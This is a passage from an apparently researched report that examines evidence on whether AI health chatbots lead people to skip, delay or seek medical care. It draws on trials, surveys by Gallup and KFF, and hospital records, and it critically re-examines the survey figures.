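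An assistant that makes people less worried could therefore help some users and endanger others. The German cases are probably closer to what people ask assistants about, since they came from patients seeking advice online. But an average over such cases is weak evidence about the rare user with a brain bleed.

### How people read certainty

Neither trial varied how confident the advice sounded, so neither can show whether a more or less certain tone would have changed anyone's choice. Ada and ChatGPT expressed uncertainty differently, but their advice and layout also differed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tone. The studies do include people's own accounts of how they decided and some questionnaire results.

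In the UK trial, one participant explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". In the chats they examined, Bean and colleagues found two people who appeared to have treated the model like a person in this way. These cases show that some users notice apparent confidence and act on it, but not how many do.

Bean and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their choices, and participants tended to be more confident when they were right. People using GPT-4o or Llama 3 were about as confident as people using their usual sources, and people using Command R+ were less confident. These results don't fit the idea that assistants make everyone overconfident, but the comparison group had mostly searched the web, which may also raise confidence. GPT-4o users were more willing than the comparison group to recommend language models to friends and family for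 medical purposes, although their decisions were no better.

The German researchers also interviewed 24 people, mostly with university degrees, who were friends, relatives or contacts of the interviewers. The participants thought aloud while using Ada or ChatGPT. Kopka and colleagues report that participants liked Ada's figures for how many people with such symptoms have each condition, and missed having them in ChatGPT. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT seemed very certain because it didn't express its uncertainty.

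Figures can also reassure people too easily. One person read that an ankle fracture, fifth on Ada's list, applied to 4 in 100 people, and answered, "Well then, I'll go with the most likely." That is a sensible way to guess a diagnosis, but a poor way to decide about care, because a less likely condition may need treatment even when the most likely one is harmless. A 4% chance of such a condition is twice the 2% threshold in the earlier example.

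Confusing advice also made several people more cautious. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Another couldn't choose between so many conditions and decided to see a doctor as soon as possible. Both doubted their own judgement because of a long list of conditions, each stated plainly, rather than a phrase like "I'm not sure", and they wanted a professional to sort it out. This is some of the best evidence that uncertainty can lead people to seek care, but they were discussing written cases, and they became more cautious whether or not the case was urgent.

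Advice to see a doctor could also fail to persuade people. ChatGPT advised one person to make a doctor's appointment as soon as possible, especially if the symptoms were new or getting worse. The person dismissed this as something one would write in a guide. They had already described their symptoms and expected an answer about those. Others trusted ChatGPT more when it referred back to details they had given. An assistant that recommends a doctor in nearly every answer may therefore have more effect if it names the symptom that prompted the advice.

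Cotte and colleagues found that a dedicated symptom-assessment platform reduced people's uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care, according to a summary in Cheng's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (2026). They looked at the care people got as well as the care they intended to seek. People received advice and reassurance together, so the finding can't show whether feeling surer helped.

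### Are these results out of date?

Both trials used models from 2024 or earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had since phased out its model used in the UK trial, and that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. According to The Star, OpenAI also said that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

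More follow-up questions would address one of the trial's main problems. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people with real symptoms, randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a Google assistant. Four versions interviewed people about their symptoms, and the fifth let them lead the conversation, as most consumer assistants do. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the fifth at suggesting the diagnosis that a professional later gave or had already given. Only 1,228 people reported such a diagnosis, so the result is little evidence about people who never saw a professional. The study also didn't measure what people decided to do.

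The models in Hua and colleagues' benchmark usually gave advice when they should have asked for more information, so even six times as many questions may not be enough.

Newer models aren't clearly better at choosing a level of care, either. In Kopka and colleagues' test of 22 ChatGPT models, accuracy didn't rise overall with newer releases. o1-mini, from 2024, scored highest, at 74%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 217 of 450 answers wrong, and 216 of those recommended more urgent care than necessary. ChatGPT-5.5 did better on a different set of cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, its advice on breathing problems matched the reference level in 77.3% of answers, with slightly more over-triage than under-triage.

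If people followed a model as cautious as GPT-5.2, they would underestimate urgency less often than the UK participants did, but they would make many more unnecessary visits. However, caution varies between products and cases. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' disputed test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the clear-cut emergencies.

The models' age is therefore a strong reason to doubt the exact percentages, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding that a model's own score doesn't predict how well its users decide. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether their users will benefit.

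Only a new trial with people can settle that, and none seems to have tested what care people choose when they use a 2026 model yet. The closest recent studies examined something else. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes one in which 98 patients in Boston talked to an AI chatbot before seeing a doctor, but they had all already booked their appointments.

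Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people when testing a new model, although they would be quicker and cheaper to use. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human average. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they were either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. Real people given the same case and assistant varied much more.

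## Do people skip or delay professional help after asking an assistant?

People can report in surveys whether they made or skipped a visit, while their choices about written cases can't show whether they get care. Hospital records are more reliable than surveys, but only one study below used them. None of these studies compared confident answers with hedged ones, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether an assistant's tone affects who gets care.

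### One in seven recent users

The most widely quoted figure comes from a late-2025 survey of 5,660 US adults by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profits that works on healthcare costs. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 14% of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days said it had led them to skip a healthcare visit.

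In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked whether there was a time when people "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" because of what they got from AI. To answer yes, people have to remember the skipped visit, work out what they would have done without AI, and decide that AI made the difference. They may be poor judges of the last two. The question also doesn't distinguish a visit that never happened from one that happened two weeks later, so some of the 14% may have delayed care rather than gone without it.

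Out of 1,000 recent users, about 140 would say they had skipped a visit, but neither Gallup's article nor West Health's press release gives a figure for visits that AI prompted. If AI led another 140 to see a doctor they wouldn't otherwise have seen, the total number of people going would stay the same. AI may prompt some visits, since 22% of people who had used it for health said it helped them identify a problem earlier.

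The survey also didn't establish whether people needed the visits they skipped. At the invented costs used earlier, skipping visits would do more harm than good overall if as few as three of the 140 people had needed theirs.

Most people who skipped a visit did not strongly trust AI health information. Only 4% of recent users trusted it strongly, while 14% skipped a visit. Perhaps someone who already suspects a problem is minor needs only a little reassurance. But the trust question was about AI health information in general, and a person who distrusts chatbots can still find a particular answer convincing.

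Most of the recent users combined AI with ordinary care. Their reasons included wanting to do their own research before seeing a doctor (59%) and after seeing one (56%). West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that 84% "still saw a healthcare provider". That is probably the share who answered no when asked if they had skipped a visit, which would include people who had no reason to see anyone that month.

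### Where the 14 million comes from

Gallup estimates that the 14% represents about 14 million US adults, but multiplying 14% by the number of users gives about 9 million. According to West Health, 25% of adults, or just over 66 million people, have used AI for health information. A total of 14 million would require 100 million recent users, or about 38% of adults.

Other figures from the survey suggest a similar number of recent users. In West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 24% of respondents, apparently counting all adults, had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. The press release puts the figure for the same topic at 59% of recent users. If both are right, recent users make up 24/59, or about 41%, of adults. The figures for physical symptoms (23% and 58%) give 40%. Of the 5,660 respondents, 2,407 (43% before weighting)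 answered the question about skipped visits.

If 40% of adults are recent users, 14% of those users is about 15 million people, and rounding could explain the difference from 14 million. This calculation is approximate because the survey's publications differ slightly. For example, West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)* gives 62% instead of 59% for research before a visit.

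The published estimate is therefore plausible, but it can't be derived from the 14% and 25% figures. It is also odd that only 25% of adults have ever used AI for health information if about 40% did so in the past month. Some people who said no to a general question may have remembered using AI when they saw a list of topics. Between 3.5% and 5.6% of adults skipped a visit, depending on which usage figure is right.

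Some news reports made the numbers more confusing. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* gives the 14% as a share of everyone polled, which would mean about 37 million adults. It also says that over 40% of recent users were unwilling or unable to pay for a visit. It seems to have added the 27% who didn't want to pay to the 14% who couldn't, which double-counts anyone who gave both reasons.

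### Who follows up?

The US health policy organisation KFF (2026) asked 1,343 adults in February and March whether they sought care after using AI. Of the 407 who had used it for physical-health advice in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider (margin of error 6 percentage points). Of the 234 who had used it for mental-health advice, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional (margin of error 8 percentage points).

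The two percentages are easy to mix up because they add up to 100. KFF's press release, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), gives the shares who did *not* follow up, so its 58% refers to mental health and its 42% to physical health.

KFF also reports that young adults were more likely to have used AI and not followed up. This is partly because more of them use AI. The table separates use from follow-up, and the shares marked with an asterisk are calculated from KFF's other figures.

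| Type of advice and age group | Used AI for it | Used AI and didn't follow up | Users who didn't follow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health, all adults | 29% | 12%* | 42% |
| Physical health, ages 18–29 | 36% | 21% | 58%* |
| Mental health, all adults | 16% | 9%* | 58% |
| Mental health, ages 18–29 | 28% | 16% | 57%* |

Young users followed up with a professional about as often as users in general for mental health, but less often for physical health, though the poll probably included few young users. Young adults also tend to be healthier, so fewer of them may have needed to see anyone.

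Not following up is often the right choice, such as when someone only wants to know how much protein to eat. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 users need care, so the ideal follow-up rate would be 5%, and 58% would be far too high. A 58% rate also doesn't show whether the people who needed care sought it, because the 580 could include all of the 50 or none of them.

Seeing a provider after asking AI doesn't show that AI encouraged the visit. For 28% of users, a major reason for asking AI was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Many of them presumably already had an appointment.

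### Cost, access and minor complaints

People might both go without care and ask an assistant because they can't afford a doctor or can't find one. In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 said they used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with at least $180,000. Across all incomes, 21% of recent users said they used AI because they had no time to make an appointment, and 16% because they couldn't access a provider.

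KFF found a similar pattern by age. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason they used AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with only 6% of users aged 50 and over. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% versus 14%), which may help explain why so few users saw a mental health professional afterwards.

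Poor access is a better explanation for KFF's figures than for Gallup's. KFF counted everyone who didn't follow up, including people who could never have afforded to. Gallup asked only about visits that people would otherwise have made. People with no way to see a doctor should have answered no to Gallup's question, although some may have answered yes because they wanted to go.

Time pressure can also affect how people act on an assistant's advice. For *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, Swenson and Sanders (2026) interviewed Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks. She uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or just monitor an ailment, and says she doesn't have time for something she feels is minor. A mildly reassuring answer might therefore be enough to keep her at work. Her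 account shows how an assistant might affect a decision, but not how often this happens or whether she has ever missed care she needed.

KFF found that 16% of US adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to get care for a physical problem. Pew Research Center gives a similar figure, 15%, for people who use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. If their complaints are mostly minor and the assistants judge them well, skipped visits save time and money. In Gallup's survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That is only a limited check on how well assistants judge complaints, because people who believed bad advice wouldn't have reported it.

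Neither Gallup nor KFF reports whether people with cost or access problems were more likely to skip a visit or not follow up. That comparison would help distinguish between the explanations, although people on low incomes differ from others in many ways besides their ability to afford care.

Swenson and Sanders conclude that, on the whole, AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care, citing a KFF poll in which about 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year. But someone who skips one visit and makes another still counts towards the 80%, so the figure could stay high even if millions of people skipped visits.

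Skipped visits may also become more common as more people use AI. In a second poll, in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Limited follow-up doesn't seem to be unique to AI. In the same poll, only 36% of people who got health information from social media said they checked it with a doctor at least most of the time.

### Do people follow the advice?

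Flathers and colleagues' audit found that assistants usually recommend a professional in their mental-health answers. If they do, people who follow their advice should get more care. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of the 63 followed the advice, and 19% checked it against other sources. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Failing to check advice can be a sign of overreliance, but some of these people may not have checked because they had already decided to ignore the answer.

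A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found higher rates. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a personal issue about health, work or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

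Of the people who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's suggestions. The 16-point difference is a better guide to the effect of seeking personal advice than the headline 75.6%, because many people apparently report following whatever a chatbot suggests. Some may have said this to seem consistent, and nobody checked what they did.

Among people who discussed health with an assistant, 73.0% said they had followed the advice. Even when people rated their problem as very severe, 62% did. People followed time-consuming or hard-to-reverse advice about as often as lower-stakes advice. If the same is true of advice to book an appointment, a clear referral could send many people to a doctor. But the 73% covers all health advice, including advice that is easier to follow than a referral.

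The researchers told all participants to treat the advice with caution. Most followed the advice anyway, but because everyone received the warning, the trial can't show whether it made them more careful. A safety-oriented prompt led GPT-4o to give slightly fewer suggestions relative to the length of the conversation, but didn't reliably change how many people followed them. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An automatic filter removed replies it classified as harmful, so the trial provides little evidence on whether people would follow dangerous advice.

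### Mental health

*AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions* (Alissa, 2026) compares how often people use AI with how confident they are in it. Alissa surveyed 134 Saudi women through social media. They rated how likely they would be to see a mental health specialist or a GP about a serious emotional problem, so the study measured whether they intended to seek care.

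Women who used AI more often for mental health information had lower intentions to seek professional help (a correlation of −0.45). In an analysis that also included barriers to care and confidence in AI's information, each extra point on the five-point scale of AI use was associated with intentions 0.42 points lower, also on a five-point scale. Confidence was not reliably associated with intentions.

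Confidence may still matter. If it leads women to use AI more, and using AI lowers their intention to seek help, an analysis that holds use constant would miss part of the effect of confidence. About 85% of the women were at least somewhat confident, which left few doubters to compare them with. The question was also about the women's own confidence in AI information, which is different from how sure the answers sounded.

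The link with frequent use could easily reflect reverse causation, as Alissa acknowledges. About 65% of the women said they found it difficult to seek professional help because they preferred to deal with problems alone, and 63% because they believed their problem wasn't serious enough. Women with these views might turn to AI because they had already decided against seeing a professional. The analysis adjusted for the number of barriers each woman reported, but not for her level of distress or previous use of mental health services.

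*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable link between how much people used a chatbot and whether they saw a professional. The survey covered people with chronic illnesses who had signed up for Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Over six months, 53.3% of 169 active users and 52.1% of 73 people who had barely used it said they had seen a therapist or counsellor. Visits to psychiatrists and primary care doctors didn't differ reliably either.

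This is weak reassurance. After adjustment for high blood pressure, the rate of therapist visits among active users could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points lower to 16 points higher than among non-users. Of the people the researchers emailed, only 4.5% of active users and 0.7% of non-users completed the survey. Three of the four authors are affiliated with the company behind Ash. A chatbot built for mental health may also handle referrals differently from a general-purpose assistant.

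### Five days of advice

People may get used to asking an assistant and become less willing to ask anyone else. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this with 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a language model daily for five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model with no personal information about them, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire.

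By the end, people in the first two groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had at the start. People whose model had the questionnaire summary felt about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Their final comfort with experts was about 0.3 standard deviations higher than that of people with the non-personalised model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a human adviser.

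Random assignment makes the difference between the groups fairly convincing, but it can't explain the drop in the other two. Every group used AI, so the drop might have come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships, or from answering the same questions twice. The experts also weren't necessarily therapists, and the study measured comfort, not whether people sought care.

### What hospital records show

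*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the only trial here that recorded whether people saw a doctor. For a month in 2025, the researchers randomly gave some patients who booked online at a large hospital in Sichuan, China, access to a health chatbot before their visit. The comparison covers 12,498 appointments, about half of them with access.

Attendance was similar with and without the chatbot, and patients missed 6.6% of appointments overall. But patients with access used the chatbot before only 17% of their visits, so an effect on users would be hard to detect. By a rough calculation, a difference of up to about 0.9 percentage points between the two groups could be due to chance, which would correspond to about 5 points among the people who used the chatbot. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect on attendance, though a modest effect remains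 possible.

The study can't show whether chatbots stop people from booking, because every participant had already booked, on average about a day ahead. Anyone an assistant had persuaded to stay at home before booking would not have been in the study.

Visits after the first appointment are slightly more informative. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, but this result was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for similarities between patients of the same doctor. Patients with access may have recovered faster or just felt less need to come back. Three to six months after the trial, patients who had been given access were about as likely as the others to visit the hospital.

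The chatbot seemed to affect what happened during appointments. Among patients with access to it, the share of visits that led to a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 percentage points. The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time when it discussed them, but added a caution 69.7% of the time when it discussed ordinary medication. This fits the idea that people act more readily on firm recommendations than on hedged ones. But the researchers didn't vary the wording, and the chatbot may have increased testing just by bringing it up. It mentioned tests in 58.2% of its replies, while patients mentioned them in only 8.5% of their messages.

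The trial also compared what patients said they would do with what they did. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access to the chatbot said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. Yet the records showed no meaningful difference in whether patients bought prescribed medicines or completed ordered tests. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so the respondents may not have been typical, but the survey alone would have suggested that the chatbot made patients less likely to follow medical advice.
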